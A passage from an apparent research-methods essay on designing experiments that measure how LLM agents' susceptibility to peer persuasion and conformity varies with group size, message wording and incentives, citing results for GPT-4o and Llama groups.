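Whether the prompt states the group's size should be a separate factor. The agent could see the same 12 messages with no information about the group, with a note that the group has 13 members, or with a note that it has 1,000. If the messages are a random sample, they provide practically the same evidence about the right answer in all three cases, so a change in susceptibility would be a response to the stated size itself.

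The wording of such a note can matter as much as the number in it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, GPT-4o groups turned against a policy in 48% of scenarios after a dissenter voiced concerns. This rose to 64% when the dissenter mentioned having spoken privately with "several people" who agreed, but fell to 25% when the dissenter reported an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the policy. Llama 3.3 70B also responded more to the first claim than to the poll (47% vs. 36%). The messages differed in more than their numbers, so these results don't show that agents respond more to vague counts than to percentages. An experiment that compares "9 peers" with "75% of peers" should therefore try several phrasings of each.

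Incentives also have to match across group sizes. The simplest solution is to offer no reward, as De Marzo and colleagues did. A reward for agreeing with a random partner also works. With the payoffs that Flint and colleagues used, choosing a word that 60% of possible partners use earns 30 points more on average than choosing the other word, whether the population has 10 members or 10,000. A reward that requires the whole group to agree would change the incentive, because a single agent's choice matters less as the group grows. If the persuaders ask for contributions to a public good, the experiment needs one version with a constant marginal per-capita return (MPCR) and another with a constant multiplier.

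### From one target to a whole population

A second stage could show how much of a group's outcome comes from changes in its members' susceptibility. The researchers would measure the agent's choice curve at every group size, then simulate each large population twice. One simulation would use the curve from the smallest group, and the other the curve measured at the population's actual size. Both would give each agent the same number of turns and start from the same mix of opinions.

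If the two simulations of a large population agree with each other but differ from a small group, interactions among more agents have changed the outcome. If the two simulations differ from each other, members are responding differently to the same balance of opinion. Running live agents at a few group sizes could then check the simulations, since real conversations contain information that a choice curve leaves out.

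Experiments should test a wide range of group sizes at close intervals. A researcher on the naming-game study, quoted by City St George's, argues that testing a single group size isn't enough because behavior "can change qualitatively along the way". For example, comparing 10 Llama agents with 1,000 would not have shown the reversal that begins at six.
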